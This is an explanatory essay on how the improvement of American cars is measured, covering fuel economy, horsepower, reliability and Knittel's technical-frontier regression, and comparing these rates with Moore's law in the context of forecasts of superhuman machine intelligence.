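# Has progress in everyday machines been exponential? How the improvement of cars is measured, and what it says about forecasts of superhuman machine intelligence

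## What does exponential improvement mean, and why are cars the usual counterexample?

People often describe technological progress as exponential. Strictly, this means that some measure of a machine's performance grows by a constant percentage each year, so that it doubles at regular intervals. Computer chips are the standard example. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, and between 1964 and 2012 that number grew by a factor of tens of millions. Cars are the usual counterexample, because a car built in 2010 carries about as many people as one built in 1964, on the same roads and at much the same speed.

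The comparison matters for forecasts of superhuman machine intelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some forecasters extrapolate trends in computing, and sceptics reply that most machines have never followed such trends. Whether cars support the sceptics' argument depends on how fast cars have improved. The longest records come from the United States, so most of what researchers know about this concerns American cars.

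Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, used his own cars as the counterexample when he spoke to the technology news site CNET. He drove a 1964 car and also owned a 2010 model, and he saw "not that much difference" between them in top speed or miles per gallon, though he granted that the newer car was safer and had many more comforts. If Moore's law fizzled, he said, computing would "start to look like the auto industry." The remark probably dates from 2012, because Scientific American's *Moore's Law*, apparently a reprint of a CNET article from that year, refers readers to a companion piece on what would happen if the law fizzled, where the remark would fit. In the main article, however, Dally thought it most probable that silicon chips would keep delivering more with each generation.

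Readers of an internet forum disputed the remark. One agreed that cars had clearly improved more slowly than computers but called the remark misleading, because a survey of repairs suggested a large drop in breakdowns within five years. Another compared a 1970 Ford with a 2012 Ford and found the newer car better on everything except price. The writer whose essay had started the discussion answered that he expected computing without Moore's law to fall back to doubling times of 10 to 25 years, which he considered normal in other advanced industries, and that he was not predicting stagnation.

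That answer is a large concession, because a measure that doubles every 25 years is still growing exponentially, at nearly 3 percent a year. Over the 46 years between Dally's two cars, it would rise to about three and a half times its starting value. Much of the disagreement was about how much change counts as "not that much difference".

### The car that improved like a computer

Computer scientists have long made the reverse comparison, imagining a car that had kept pace with computers. A lecture slide by Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington, *Grasping the extent of progress*, describes a hypothetical 30 years in which transportation improved as fast as information technology in size, cost, performance and energy efficiency. Brown University's *Finally, If Cars…* (2005), a slide that credits Lazowska and is dated 1996, lists the results. The car would be the size of a toaster, cost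 $200, go 100,000 miles per hour and travel 150,000 miles on a gallon of fuel. According to the slide, it would also blow up two or three times a day and kill everyone inside.

The slide gives no starting values, but 100 miles per hour and 15 miles per gallon are plausible. Compared with a car like that, the imaginary car is a thousand times faster and ten thousand times more economical. Over 30 years, that is an improvement of about 26 percent a year in speed and 36 percent a year in fuel economy, so "the rate of information technology" in the joke covers two different rates.

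Later versions mostly concern speed, and their results vary widely. *Still using Moore’s Law to beat up on the automotive industry?*, written for Tech Design Forum by Andrew Macleod of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, discusses a 2016 calculation by The Economist. The magazine started from the Ferrari Daytona, the world's fastest car in 1971, the year Intel launched its 4004 processor. It calculated that if cars had improved at the same rate as chips, the fastest would have reached a tenth of the speed of light by 2016. NextDraft's *Moore, Moore, Moore* quotes a Guardian passage in which Tim Cross also started from 1971 but got 420 million miles per hour by 2015, nearly two-thirds of the speed of light. In New Humanist's *why you might not want the most powerful computer imaginable*, Marcus Chown gave a speed close to that of light and fuel economy of 350 million miles per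 gallon. *When The Chips Are Down* (Bentley, 2018) started from 1965 and got more than 17.6 billion kilometres per hour, about sixteen times the speed of light.

Part of the spread comes from the starting year. At one doubling every two years, starting in 1965 rather than 1971 multiplies the answer by eight. The choice of quantity matters as well. The Economist's article mentioned growth from 2,300 transistors on a chip to 1.75 billion, a factor of about 760,000. Dividing a tenth of the speed of light by that factor gives the car of 1971 a top speed of 88 miles per hour. Every Ferrari was faster than that, so the magazine must have multiplied by a smaller factor than the growth in transistors.

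Macleod mentioned in passing that the comparison has an "obvious apples-to-oranges problem." The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that Moore's original graph shows the number of components on an integrated circuit, and people don't buy computers for their number of components. Top speed is a performance measure, a quantity used to indicate how well a machine does its job. It is a poor one for a family car, because speed limits and traffic restrict how much of that speed the driver can use.

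Cars also have to stay large enough to carry people. Sam Fuller, chief technology officer of the chip maker Analog Devices, said in the Scientific American article that cars and planes have to deal with the size and mass of human bodies, while bits have no fundamental size or weight. The line about daily explosions is a fair criticism of computers, since speed, price and mileage leave out reliability and safety. Macleod wanted journalists to use cars as the example of impressive progress for once. He suggested Google's self-driving cars, which had covered more than a million miles before the first accident that their software caused. He was arguing a case, but his example does show that progress in cars can be measured in many ways besides speed.

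### Four paths of improvement

Improvement is linear when it adds the same absolute amount each year, so that the yearly percentage falls, and exponential when it adds the same percentage each year, even a small one. Pemberton (2016), in *Powers of two (Internet 2016)*, contrasts a tap that adds the same amount of water to a bath every minute, which is linear, with a bank account that earns 3 percent interest, which is exponential. The account's balance is multiplied by 1.03 every year, so the sum added keeps growing.

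People often confuse two other paths with these. In accelerating improvement, the yearly percentage gain rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. An S-curve starts slowly, rises steeply and levels off as it approaches a limit. The table shows how a measure that starts at 100 changes over 50 years on each path.

| Year | Linear: 2 points a year | Exponential: 2% a year | Accelerating: 2% in the first year, then 0.1 percentage points more each year | S-curve: limit of 300 |
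|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 122 | 127 | 105 |
| 20 | 140 | 149 | 179 | 145 |
| 30 | 160 | 181 | 276 | 255 |
| 40 | 180 | 221 | 470 | 295 |
| 50 | 200 | 269 | 878 | 300 |

The last column uses the formula 100 + 200 / (1 + e^(−(t − 25)/4)), where t is the year, so the rise is steepest in year 25.

In the linear column, the yearly gain of 2 points is 2 percent of the measure in the first year but only about 1 percent in the fiftieth. The exponential column doubles every 35 years. In the accelerating column, the first doubling takes about 23 years, the second 14 and the third 11. Many people have this accelerating path in mind when they say "exponential", which causes much of the confusion about cars.

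In year 20, three of the four columns are between 140 and 149, so someone who knew only the values for years 0 and 20 could not tell which path the measure was on. The S-curve even ends above the exponential column, although it has almost stopped rising by then. Moore expected his own curve to reach a limit. He said in 2007 that any physical quantity that grows exponentially "comes to some kind of an end."

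Many measures of cars improve by falling, such as deaths per mile driven or repairs per year. The same definitions apply to them with the sign reversed. A death rate that falls by 3 percent a year halves about every 23 years, which is also exponential improvement.

Improvement that is linear in one measure is not linear in its inverse, though. Raising fuel economy from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves 5 gallons on a 100-mile journey, but raising it from 20 to 30 saves less than 2. Exponential improvement is exponential in both measures, because if miles per gallon grow by a constant percentage each year, gallons per mile shrink by a constant percentage each year.

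### Yearly rates and doubling times

To find the average yearly rate r from two readings taken n years apart, divide the later by the earlier, take the nth root and subtract 1:

r = (end / start)^(1/n) − 1

Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, uses fuel economy as an example in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*. New American passenger cars, excluding SUVs and pickups, went from 13.5 miles per gallon in 1973 to 37 in 2014. That is a 2.74-fold increase over 41 years, or about 2.5 percent a year, compounded.

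The doubling time T is the number of years after which (1 + r)^T equals 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

A measure that improves by 1.5 percent a year doubles in about 47 years (0.693 / 0.0149). At 2.5 percent a year it doubles in about 28 years, and at 40 percent, roughly the pace of Moore's law, in about 2 years. Over the 46 years between Dally's two cars, a measure would double at the lowest rate, triple at the middle one, and grow by a factor of about five million at the highest.

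The choice of compounding convention affects growth rates for chips noticeably but hardly matters for cars. Smil writes that Moore's law settled down to a doubling every 18 months, "or an exponential growth rate of 46 percent a year." That figure is ln 2 divided by 1.5, which is correct for continuous compounding, where growth adds to the base at every instant. If growth is compounded once a year, the same doubling time requires a rate of 59 percent, because 2^(1/1.5) is 1.59. Xconomy's *What Will the End of Moore’s Law Mean for Consumers?* puts Moore's pace at 60 percent a year, which differs from Smil's figure mostly because of the convention used.

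A reader who takes 46 percent as an annually compounded rate will calculate a doubling time of 22 months and a 44-fold gain over ten years, whereas doubling every 18 months gives a gain of about 100-fold. For Smil's cars, the continuous and annually compounded rates both round to 2.5 percent. Dividing his 46 percent by his 2.5 percent therefore suggests that chips improve about 18 times as fast as cars, but the ratio is nearer 24 when both rates are compounded annually. Under either convention, his conclusion holds that most technology outside microchips improves at rates an order of magnitude lower.

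According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, the 18-month figure comes from the Intel executive David House, who was predicting chip performance. Performance improved because chips had both more transistors and faster ones. Moore's own figure after 1975 was a doubling every two years, or 41 percent growth a year.

Even a simple count of transistors can give two rates of improvement. Scientific American lists about 30 transistors on a chip in 1964 and 1.4 billion on an Intel chip from 2012, a gain of about 44 percent a year. But the later chip had 40 times the area, so the gain per square millimetre was about 34 percent a year.

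### Three claims about cars

"Cars improve exponentially", "cars improve like chips" and "car progress accelerates" are separate claims, and the first can be true while the other two are false. If a measure of cars grows by a steady 2 percent a year, it is improving exponentially, but at about a twentieth of the yearly rate of chips, and its growth rate isn't increasing.

Dally's claim that cars don't improve the way chips do and the forum readers' claim that cars improve a good deal could both be true.

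An average rate isn't enough to support the first claim, however, because it can be calculated from any two readings, whatever happened in between. The linear column in the table averages 1.4 percent a year over its 50 years but isn't exponential. Smil's 2.5 percent is compatible with a burst of improvement followed by a long pause. Showing that cars have improved exponentially requires evidence that the percentage stayed roughly constant throughout the period.

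Even chips have not improved at a constant rate. Intel's processors gained only 10 to 20 percent a year between 2009 and 2012, according to Xconomy, or a doubling every four to seven years. By contrast, *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post by Merritt on Nvidia's blog, reports a 2023 talk in which Dally spoke of a "post-Moore's law era" and described a thousandfold gain over ten years, or a doubling every year. This is Nvidia's own claim, and it covers only one task, running trained AI models on a single graphics processor.

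### Faster, or safer?

Another forum exchange, in 2011, centred on which measure to use. It concerned a book by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who argues that technological progress accelerates by a general law. One participant offered transportation as a counterexample, saying that it had progressed extremely rapidly for decades and then made no meaningful progress for four more. He pointed out that the Blackbird, a military jet, and the supersonic Concorde dated from about 40 years earlier and had both gone out of service, and that the speed record for manned aircraft had stood since 1976.

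Another participant doubted that these aircraft proved much about technology. Satellites had taken over the Blackbird's reconnaissance work, and Concorde had lost money. He thought engineers could probably build a faster passenger plane, but nobody would buy it. On this view, aircraft speeds may have stopped rising as much from a lack of demand as from the limits of engineering, and the same doubt applies to the top speed of cars.

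A third reply dealt with cars directly. The writer argued that although cars were not getting faster, fatal accidents per mile driven had fallen steeply, so the technology was advancing steadily by a measure people care about a great deal. He acknowledged that he was using "technology" broadly, to include airbags, highway design and breath tests for drunk drivers. Deaths per mile measure the whole system of driving, and some of the improvement would have happened even if the cars had stayed the same.

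The first participant then conceded that "no meaningful progress" had been an overstatement. But he said "advancing steadily" was one too, since the cars of 2011 improved much less on those of the 1950s than those had on the horse carriages of the 1890s. He added that even steady advances would count against the supposed trend of exponential progress and accelerating returns. He was right that steady advance contradicts acceleration, but it can still be exponential, as it would be if deaths per mile fell by the same percentage every year.

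## How fast have cars improved on the measures recorded longest?

The best yearly figures for American cars come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 1975 it has collected data on every new model of light vehicle (cars, SUVs, vans and pickups) sold in the country. EPA (2026), the latest edition of its trends report, has final figures up to model year 2024.

The table lists the EPA's figures alongside some shorter records. The top speeds come from the US Department of Energy, which took them from the EPA's 2009 edition. The figure for problems comes from the Consumer Reports survey that a forum reader cited against Dally. Sivak and Schoettle (2017) quote the average age in *On-Road Fuel Economy of Vehicles in the United States*.

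| Measure | Start | End | Years | Average yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy, new vehicles | 13.1 mpg (1975) | 27.2 mpg (2024) | 49 | +1.5% |
| Horsepower, new vehicles | 137 (1975) | 258 (2024) | 49 | +1.3% |
| Weight, new vehicles | 4,060 lb (1975) | 4,354 lb (2024) | 49 | +0.1% |
| Calculated time from 0 to 60 mph | 15.6 s (1980) | 7.5 s (2024) | 44 | −1.7% |
| Top speed | 107 mph (1980) | 139 mph (2009) | 29 | +0.9% |
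| Engine power per litre | about 28 hp (1975) | about 94 hp (2024) | 49 | +2.5% |
| Problems in five-year-old cars (2005 = 100) | 100 (2005) | about 67 (about 2010) | 5 | −8% |
| Average age of vehicles on the road | no early value | 11.6 years (2016) | – | – |

Power per litre is a rough figure, calculated by dividing average horsepower by average engine size. The 2024 figure excludes plug-in cars. The table includes weight because it affects the other measures, though a heavier car is not in itself better. The table has only one reading for average age, which is not enough to calculate a rate of change.

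Apart from weight, the long records show changes of about 1 to 2.5 percent a year. At those rates a measure takes 28 to 77 years to double. Reliability seems to have improved much faster, but the data cover only five years.

The acceleration times need some caution, because the EPA calculates most of them from each vehicle's specifications, and changes in its method have changed the rate of improvement. The older figures in the Department of Energy's table fall from 14.3 seconds in 1980 to 9.5 in 2009, or 1.4 percent a year. The current ones fall from 15.6 seconds in 1980 to 8.8 in 2010, or 1.9 percent a year. Autoblog's *Every car is now a performance car* (2011) uses another older edition of the figures and reports 14.1 seconds for 1975 and 9.5 for 2010, a fall of only 1.1 percent a year. That rate is lower partly because it starts in 1975, just before cars lost power.

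### Three phases of fuel economy

The EPA divides its fuel economy record into three phases. In the first, from 1975 to 1987, the average new vehicle went from 13.1 to 22.0 mpg, a gain of 4.4 percent a year. Most of the gain came by 1982, when the average was 21.1 mpg. From 1979 to 1980 alone, the average rose 21 percent as car makers replaced eight-cylinder engines with smaller ones.

The 1973 oil embargo pushed Congress to act. According to DieselNet's *USA*, a 1975 law aimed to double the fuel economy of new cars, from 13.6 mpg in 1974 to 27.5 mpg by 1985. Carmakers met the target on the official test, but partly by building lighter and less powerful cars. By 1981 the average vehicle was 21 percent lighter and had a quarter less horsepower.

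In the second phase, from 1987 to 2004, the average fell 0.8 percent a year, to 19.3 mpg. Carmakers were under little pressure to do better. *Summary of Fuel Economy Performance* (2014), from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency that administers the standards, lists the same requirement of 27.5 mpg for passenger cars in every year from 1990 to 2010. Buyers were also moving to SUVs and pickups. Sedans and wagons held roughly steady, at 23.0 mpg in 1985 and 23.5 in 2005, so most of the decline came from this shift. Engines kept improving, but the gains went into more powerful, heavier vehicles, a trade-off that the economist Christopher Knittel later tried to quantify.

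Fuel economy, power and weight have all generally risen since 2004. Average fuel economy rose 1.7 percent a year over those 20 years, reaching 27.2 mpg in 2024.

A single exponential fits this history poorly. The curve through the first and last values grows 1.5 percent a year and gives 15.7 mpg for 1987, when new vehicles averaged 22.0. It doesn't reach 22.0 until about 2010. A fairer test is to fit the curve to all 50 yearly values, by least squares on their logarithms. The best fit grows only 0.8 percent a year and starts at 17.2 mpg, nearly a third above the true value for 1975. If growth had been steady, the two methods would have given almost the same rate.

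Fuel economy rose by 41 percent in the 20 years after 2004, although the record until then had looked like an S-curve. It had risen steeply, levelled off and then made no progress for 17 years, so anyone studying it in 2004 could reasonably have concluded that fuel economy had reached its limit.

The EPA has changed how it estimates real-world fuel economy, and a car from the 1980s would get a somewhat lower figure under today's method. The actual gain since then is therefore slightly larger than the recorded gain.

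### How much of the recent rise is due to electric cars?

The EPA counts electric cars in its average by converting the electricity they use into an equivalent amount of gasoline. Without battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, the 2024 average would have been 25.6 mpg, which is 1.7 mpg lower by the agency's unrounded figures. Excluding them reduces the yearly rate of improvement since 1975 only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent.

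The effect on recent years is much larger. EPA (2026) reports that average fuel economy rose by 2.3 mpg from 2019 to 2024 with plug-in cars included and by 1.0 mpg without them, so they account for more than half of the gain. Seven of the large manufacturers improved only because of plug-in cars, and the fuel economy of their other vehicles fell.

Electric cars brought a jump in efficiency, but the best of them have since improved at about the long-run rate for all new vehicles. The most efficient vehicle on sale in 2015, the electric BMW i3, got the equivalent of 121.3 mpg. The 2024 leader, the Hyundai Ioniq 6, got 137.0, a gain of about 1.4 percent a year. The average for new vehicles can still rise quickly while buyers switch from gasoline to electricity, but this growth ends once most of them have switched.

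### Why does Smil get 2.5 percent and the EPA 1.5?

Smil's 2.5 percent a year in IEEE Spectrum and the EPA's 1.5 percent are both rates of improvement in the fuel economy of new American vehicles. The next table changes the EPA's calculation one step at a time until it matches Smil's.

| Calculation | Start | End | Years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, all new vehicles, 1975–2024 | 13.1 mpg | 27.2 mpg | 49 | 1.50% |
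| The same, but ending in 2014 | 13.1 mpg | 24.1 mpg | 39 | 1.58% |
| Sedans and wagons only | 13.5 mpg | 28.4 mpg | 39 | 1.93% |
| Laboratory value for passenger cars in 2014 | 13.5 mpg | 36.4 mpg | 39 | 2.58% |
| Smil, 1973–2014 | 13.5 mpg | 37 mpg | 41 | 2.49% |

The period makes little difference. Vehicle mix adds about a third of a percentage point, because sedans and wagons fell from 81 percent of new vehicles in 1975 to 49 percent in 2014, and the SUVs and pickups that replaced them use more fuel. The test adds the most, about two-thirds of a point.

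NHTSA's 36.4 mpg is a laboratory result. The law requires the agencies to judge compliance by two test cycles, one for city and one for highway driving, although the EPA says these no longer reflect real driving accurately. For its own estimates, the EPA adds tests with hot and cold weather, higher speeds and harder acceleration, and gives more weight to highway driving. It warns readers not to compare the two kinds of figures.

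Smil gives no source for his values, but he probably used the laboratory average, because his 37 mpg is so close to it. The 2014 figure was a projection when NHTSA published it. NHTSA's *Fleet Fuel Economy Performance Report* (2019) gives later values that are almost the same, 36.3 mpg for domestic cars and 36.9 for imports.

It is harder to tell whether his starting value is a road or a laboratory figure. It matches the EPA's real-world estimate for sedans in 1975, and if it is a road figure, he compared a road value with a laboratory value. But it is also close to DieselNet's 13.6 mpg for new cars in 1974, the baseline for a law whose target was a laboratory figure. If he used that baseline, his comparison is consistent and includes a large gain from just before the EPA's record begins. Austin and Hellman (1974), in *Fuel Economy of the 1975 Models*, estimated that the 1975 models were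 13.8 percent more economical than the 1974 models, assuming the same mix of models.

Adding that gain to DieselNet's figure gives about 15.5 mpg for 1975 on the laboratory test. Mileage on that test then rose 2.2 percent a year, to 36.4 mpg in 2014, still faster than the 1.9 percent a year for sedans on the EPA's real-world estimate. The remaining difference arises because laboratory results exceeded the real-world estimate by about 15 percent in 1975 and 28 percent in 2014.

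Sources also give different figures for new cars in 1974, though this difference matters less. Congressional Digest's *Fuel Economy Overview* (2002) gives 12.9 mpg and DieselNet gives 13.6, which changes the yearly rate of improvement over 40 years by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Another way to measure fuel economy is to divide the miles people drove by the fuel they burned. Measured this way, Sivak and Schoettle found, the average car on the road improved from 13.4 mpg in 1973 to 23.9 in 2015, or 1.4 percent a year. Old cars lower this average, since new vehicles sold in 2016 made up only 6.7 percent of those on the road.

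Smil's figure therefore overstates what drivers gained. The real-world rate of 1.9 percent is a better estimate for sedans, and 1.5 percent is better for all the vehicles Americans bought.

### Power and acceleration

Power has followed a smoother path than fuel economy, but it hasn't grown by a constant percentage either. Average horsepower fell to 102 in 1981 and has risen in almost every year since. It grew by 3.2 percent a year until 2004 and by 1.0 percent a year over the next two decades. The fall in acceleration times also slowed, from 2.9 percent a year between 1980 and 1995 to about 1 percent a year between 1995 and 2024.

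The most regular trend in the EPA's report is in engine power relative to engine size, and it is linear. Gasoline engines have gained about 0.02 horsepower per cubic inch (1.2 horsepower per litre) every year for 50 years, through the change from carburettors to fuel injection and the spread of turbochargers. The agency calls the rate "remarkably steady" and sees no sign of it slowing. Because the same amount is added each year to a larger total, the yearly gain has fallen from about 4 percent in 1975 to little more than 1 percent today.

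Some of this progress did not raise miles per gallon. The fuel an engine burns per horsepower has fallen by more than 70 percent since 1975, or at least 2.4 percent a year, much faster than miles per gallon has improved.

### Has so little changed?

Average fuel economy and top speed both rose a good deal, though Dally's two cars may well have been similar on both measures. According to Congressional Digest, new cars averaged 14.8 mpg in 1967. In 2010, sedans and wagons averaged 26.2 mpg on the EPA's real-world estimate, about 1.8 times the 1967 figure, and passenger cars averaged 33.9 mpg on the laboratory test, about 2.3 times that figure. Top speed rose by 30 percent between 1980 and 2009.

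The forum reader who compared a 1970 Ford Maverick with a 2012 Ford Focus said the newer car had roughly twice the engine power and 1.5 to 2 times the gas mileage. Over 42 years, doubling requires growth of 1.7 percent a year, and a 1.5-fold increase requires 1.0 percent. These rates are close to the long-run averages, so the comparison is broadly plausible.

The upper end of the mileage range is doubtful. Jalopnik's *How The Average MPG In The '70s Compares To The Average MPG* gives 22 mpg for the 1970 Maverick, and twice that is 44. The EPA's lists of the most economical gasoline cars, excluding hybrids, show the tiny Smart Fortwo at 36.8 mpg in 2010 and the Mitsubishi Mirage at 39.5 in 2015. A Focus would have had to beat both to reach 44 mpg, which is unlikely. But the 22 mpg figure may be too high. If the Maverick got 18 mpg, a Focus that matched the average sedan of 2012, at 27.6 mpg,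 would have been about 1.5 times as economical.

The reader also noted that the Focus cost about twice as much after adjusting for inflation, so buyers got about the same horsepower per dollar as in 1970, and somewhat fewer miles per gallon for each dollar of the purchase price.

Comparisons between two cars can support almost any conclusion about progress. The 1975 Honda Civic got 28.3 mpg, slightly more than the average sedan of 2012. General Motors' small Metro got 53.4 mpg in 1990, while the best non-hybrid gasoline car of 2024 got 41.6. The EPA's change of method exaggerates that decline because it affects very economical cars most, but a Metro owner who bought an ordinary new car would still have used more fuel.

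The reliability data are the strongest evidence against Dally, but also the most limited. Consumer Reports found that five-year-old vehicles had about a third fewer problems than vehicles of the same age had in April 2005. The survey seems to date from about 2010. If so, problems fell by about 8 percent a year, a rate that would halve them every eight or nine years. Owners of about two-thirds of the vehicles reported no problems.

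That pace can't have lasted long. If problems had fallen by 8 percent a year since 1964, five-year-old cars in 1964 would have had more than 40 times as many as five-year-old cars in 2010. Since about a third of the later cars had at least one problem, the average five-year-old car in 1964 would have had at least 14 in the period that the survey covered. Reliability probably improved in bursts, as fuel economy did, and the two surveys, taken five years apart, may have been done during one of them.

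The average vehicle on the road was 11.6 years old in 2016, which is consistent with cars lasting longer. But age measures durability only indirectly, because people also keep old cars when they can't afford new ones.

### Was progress faster before 1975?

Fuel economy got worse for decades before the oil embargo. Sivak and Schoettle's figures begin in 1923, when the average for all vehicles, including trucks and buses, was 14.0 mpg. It stayed near that level until 1935, then fell to 11.9 mpg in 1973. Separate figures for cars begin in 1936 and show a drop from 15.3 to 13.4 mpg by 1973. According to Sivak and Schoettle, engines and transmissions improved in those years, but manufacturers used the gains for power and acceleration.

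Both Smil and the EPA therefore start near the lowest point in the record, which makes the later improvement look more typical than it was. Measured from 1936 instead of 1973, the fuel economy of cars on the road rose by only 0.6 percent a year to 2015.

Growth in power, by contrast, has slowed. The Autopian's *It Feels Like Cars Are Changing Less Than They Used To* lists 8 horsepower for Ford's first model, in 1903, and 20 for the Model T, in production from 1909. Power therefore grew by a factor of 2.5 in six years, or 16 percent a year. From the Model T to the average new vehicle of 1975, which had 137 horsepower, it grew about 3 percent a year, more than twice the 1.3 percent of the following half-century. The early rates are rough because they compare single models with each other and with an average, but the slowdown is too large to be explained by the choice of cars.

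Horsepower figures don't reflect many of the early changes. By the 1920s, the Model T had gained electric lights and an electric starter. Car makers settled on a common layout of pedals, wheel and gear lever by the 1930s, and automatic transmissions began to spread in the 1950s. The writer compared gasoline Fords made 20 years apart and found the smallest difference between 2003 and 2023. He thought engineers had already made the easy improvements and were now making refinements that drivers notice less.

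The EPA's figures give some support to that explanation. In the 20 years to 2004, average horsepower nearly doubled while fuel economy fell 8 percent. In the 20 years to 2024, leaving out plug-in cars, horsepower rose only 16 percent while fuel economy rose 33 percent. Drivers feel extra power every time they accelerate but notice better mileage mainly when they pay for fuel.

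## How is technical progress separated from the choice of heavier and more powerful cars?

When engineers get more work out of a gallon of fuel, a car maker can build the same car as before with better mileage, or a heavier and faster car with the same mileage. Average mileage rises only in the first case, so it understates technical progress whenever buyers choose heavier and faster cars.

Economists separate technical progress from the choice of heavier and more powerful cars by estimating a technical frontier. The frontier is the set of best combinations of fuel economy, weight and power that car makers can build at a given cost in a given year. Within a year, a maker can trade one quality for another along the frontier, for example by fitting a smaller engine to save fuel. Technical progress moves the frontier, so a car of the same weight and power can go further on a gallon than it could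 have the year before.

### Knittel's regression

*Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel 2011) estimates how far the frontier moved in the United States between 1980 and 2006. Its data cover nearly every model on sale in those years, with about 14,400 observations of cars and 12,600 of light trucks (pickups, vans and SUVs). Each observation includes fuel economy on the official laboratory test, weight, maximum horsepower and maximum torque (the engine's turning force).

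Simple plots of these data already show a large shift. A 3,000-pound car got roughly 10 mpg more in 2006 than in 1980, and a 150-horsepower car roughly 12 mpg more. But heavy cars usually have powerful engines too, so separating the effects of weight and power takes a regression:

ln(mpg) = T + β₁ ln(weight) + β₂ ln(horsepower) + β₃ ln(torque) + controls + error

The model relates the logarithm of a vehicle's fuel economy to its model year, weight, horsepower and torque, with adjustments for factors such as a manual transmission or a diesel engine. The method resembles hedonic regression, which economists use to estimate how much each feature adds to a product's price, but the outcome here is miles per gallon instead of price.

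Because the regression uses logarithms, each β is the percentage change in mpg associated with a 1 percent change in that attribute. T is the year effect, which is the same for all vehicles of one model year and zero for 1980. If a 1980 car and a 2006 car have the same weight, horsepower and torque, the regression predicts that the 2006 car gets e^T times as many miles per gallon. Knittel interprets this factor as the shift of the frontier.

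For cars, he found that 10 percent less weight goes with over 4 percent more miles per gallon, and 10 percent less horsepower with about 2.7 percent more. Torque made almost no difference. For light trucks the effect of weight was similar, at 3.6 percent, but torque mattered more than horsepower, probably because makers tune truck engines for towing.

His main result is that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60 percent from 1980 to 2006 if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. That is about 1.8 percent a year, a rate that would double fuel economy in 39 years. Average fuel economy actually rose by only 15 percent, or 0.5 percent a year.

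"Nearly 60 percent" is a little low for cars. T for cars reaches 0.49 to 0.52 in 2006, depending on the version of the regression, so e^T is 1.62 to 1.69, a gain of 62 to 69 percent. For light trucks the gain is 59 to 64 percent. The working paper, *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel 2009), gave nearly 50 percent, perhaps because it treated a change of 0.49 in the logarithm as a gain of 49 percent.

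### Where the gain went

The trade-offs make it possible to check whether extra weight and power can account for the gap between 60 percent and 15 percent. According to Dizikes, in *The case of the missing gas mileage*, an MIT News article on the study, the average vehicle sold in 2006 was 26 percent heavier than in 1980 and had 107 percent more horsepower. With the trade-offs for cars, this gives:

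1.60 × 1.26^(−0.419) × 2.07^(−0.262) ≈ 1.60 × 0.91 × 0.83 ≈ 1.2

The added weight reduced the possible mileage by about 9 percent, and the added power reduced it by about 17 percent. That leaves a gain of about 20 percent, not far from the actual 15 percent. Dizikes reports that the average could have risen from about 23 to 37 miles per gallon, but reached about 27.

This calculation leaves out torque. If torque rose by about a third, as Knittel assumed for cars, the remaining gain falls to between 18 and 19 percent. The calculation also treats every vehicle as a car, although light trucks rose from about 20 percent of sales in 1980 to 51 percent in 2004. In his 2006 data, the average light truck got roughly 7 percent fewer miles per gallon than a car of the same weight and power would have, so the shift to trucks lowered average fuel economy a little more.

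The agreement is partly luck, because the same calculation leaves a gain of 25 percent if it starts from the 67 percent that his preferred regression implies for cars. It still supports the general conclusion that most of the progress went into weight and power, and more into power than weight.

### What moved the frontier

Several inventions contributed to the shift of 60 percent. Fuel injection replaced carburettors. Engineers moved the camshaft, which opens the valves, to the top of the engine, eliminating parts that caused friction. They also gave each cylinder more than two valves, which lets air and exhaust flow more freely, and later varied the timing of the valves to suit driving conditions. Knittel cites engineering studies that estimate savings of 2 to 5 percent from extra valves and 2 to 3 percent from variable timing.

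Transmissions also improved. More gears let an engine run near its most efficient speed more of the time, and a lock-up device in automatic transmissions reduced the energy wasted at highway speeds. Front-wheel drive, better tyres, smoother body shapes and better lubricants also saved fuel. Even carburettors became more efficient, because their makers borrowed ideas from fuel injection.

### How reliable is the estimate?

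The main difficulty is that Knittel couldn't observe how much makers spent on fuel-saving technology. He assumed that the cost of a vehicle is the sum of two separate parts:

cost = C₁(mpg, weight, horsepower, torque, related technology, year) + C₂(everything else, year)

The second part covers features such as interior quality. His frontier shows what makers could build with the first part held constant. If makers spent more on the first part in 2006 than in 1980, some of the measured shift came from more expensive engines and transmissions, and the frontier moved less than he estimated.

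To check this, Knittel added each vehicle's price to the regression, and separately compared ordinary and luxury brands from the same five companies. The estimated gain for cars fell from 67 percent to between 58 and 65 percent, so higher spending probably explains only a small part of it. But price is an imperfect guide to cost because profit margins may have changed as the industry changed, which is why he had avoided using prices to estimate the cost function.

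He also assumed that the trade-offs stayed the same for 26 years. When he fixed them at their values for 1980 to 1982, the gain for cars was 53 percent with one form of the equation and 86 percent with another. When he matched each 2006 car to the four most similar cars of 1980, the gain was 61 percent. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but every estimate is far above the actual rise in mileage.

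His fuel economy figures come from the laboratory test, and the gap between that test and real driving has widened since 1975. If the gap for sedans grew at a steady rate, progress in real driving was about 0.3 percentage points a year slower than his estimate.

### Lighter structures and quicker acceleration

The regression misses some kinds of progress. If engineers replace a steel part with a lighter one that does the same job, the regression treats the weight reduction as if the maker had chosen to build a smaller car. It also doesn't count quicker acceleration from the same horsepower as progress.

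In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Fuel Economy Regulations and Efficiency Technology Improvements in U.S. Cars Since 1975*, MacKenzie (2013) tried to include both. He first ran a regression much like Knittel's on different data, from the EPA, and got almost the same shift for 1980 to 2006, 0.503 in the logarithm against Knittel's 0.512. He then replaced horsepower with the time a car takes to reach 60 mph. This raised his estimate of technical progress, because recent cars accelerated 20 to 30 percent faster than 1970s cars with similar specifications.

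Finally, he added up the weight that new materials, smaller engines and better body designs had saved between 1975 and 2009, which came to about 790 kg per car. New features and larger sizes would have added at least 250 kg over the same period. The table gives his estimates of how far fuel use per mile could have fallen, with the equivalent rise in miles per gallon.

| Held at its 1975 level | Fall in fuel use per mile, 1975–2009 | Miles per gallon multiplied by | Yearly rise in mpg |
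|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (actual cars) | 50% | 2.0 | about 2.1% |
| Weight and power | about 50% | 2.0 | about 2.1% |
| Weight and acceleration | nearly 60% | 2.4 | about 2.6% |
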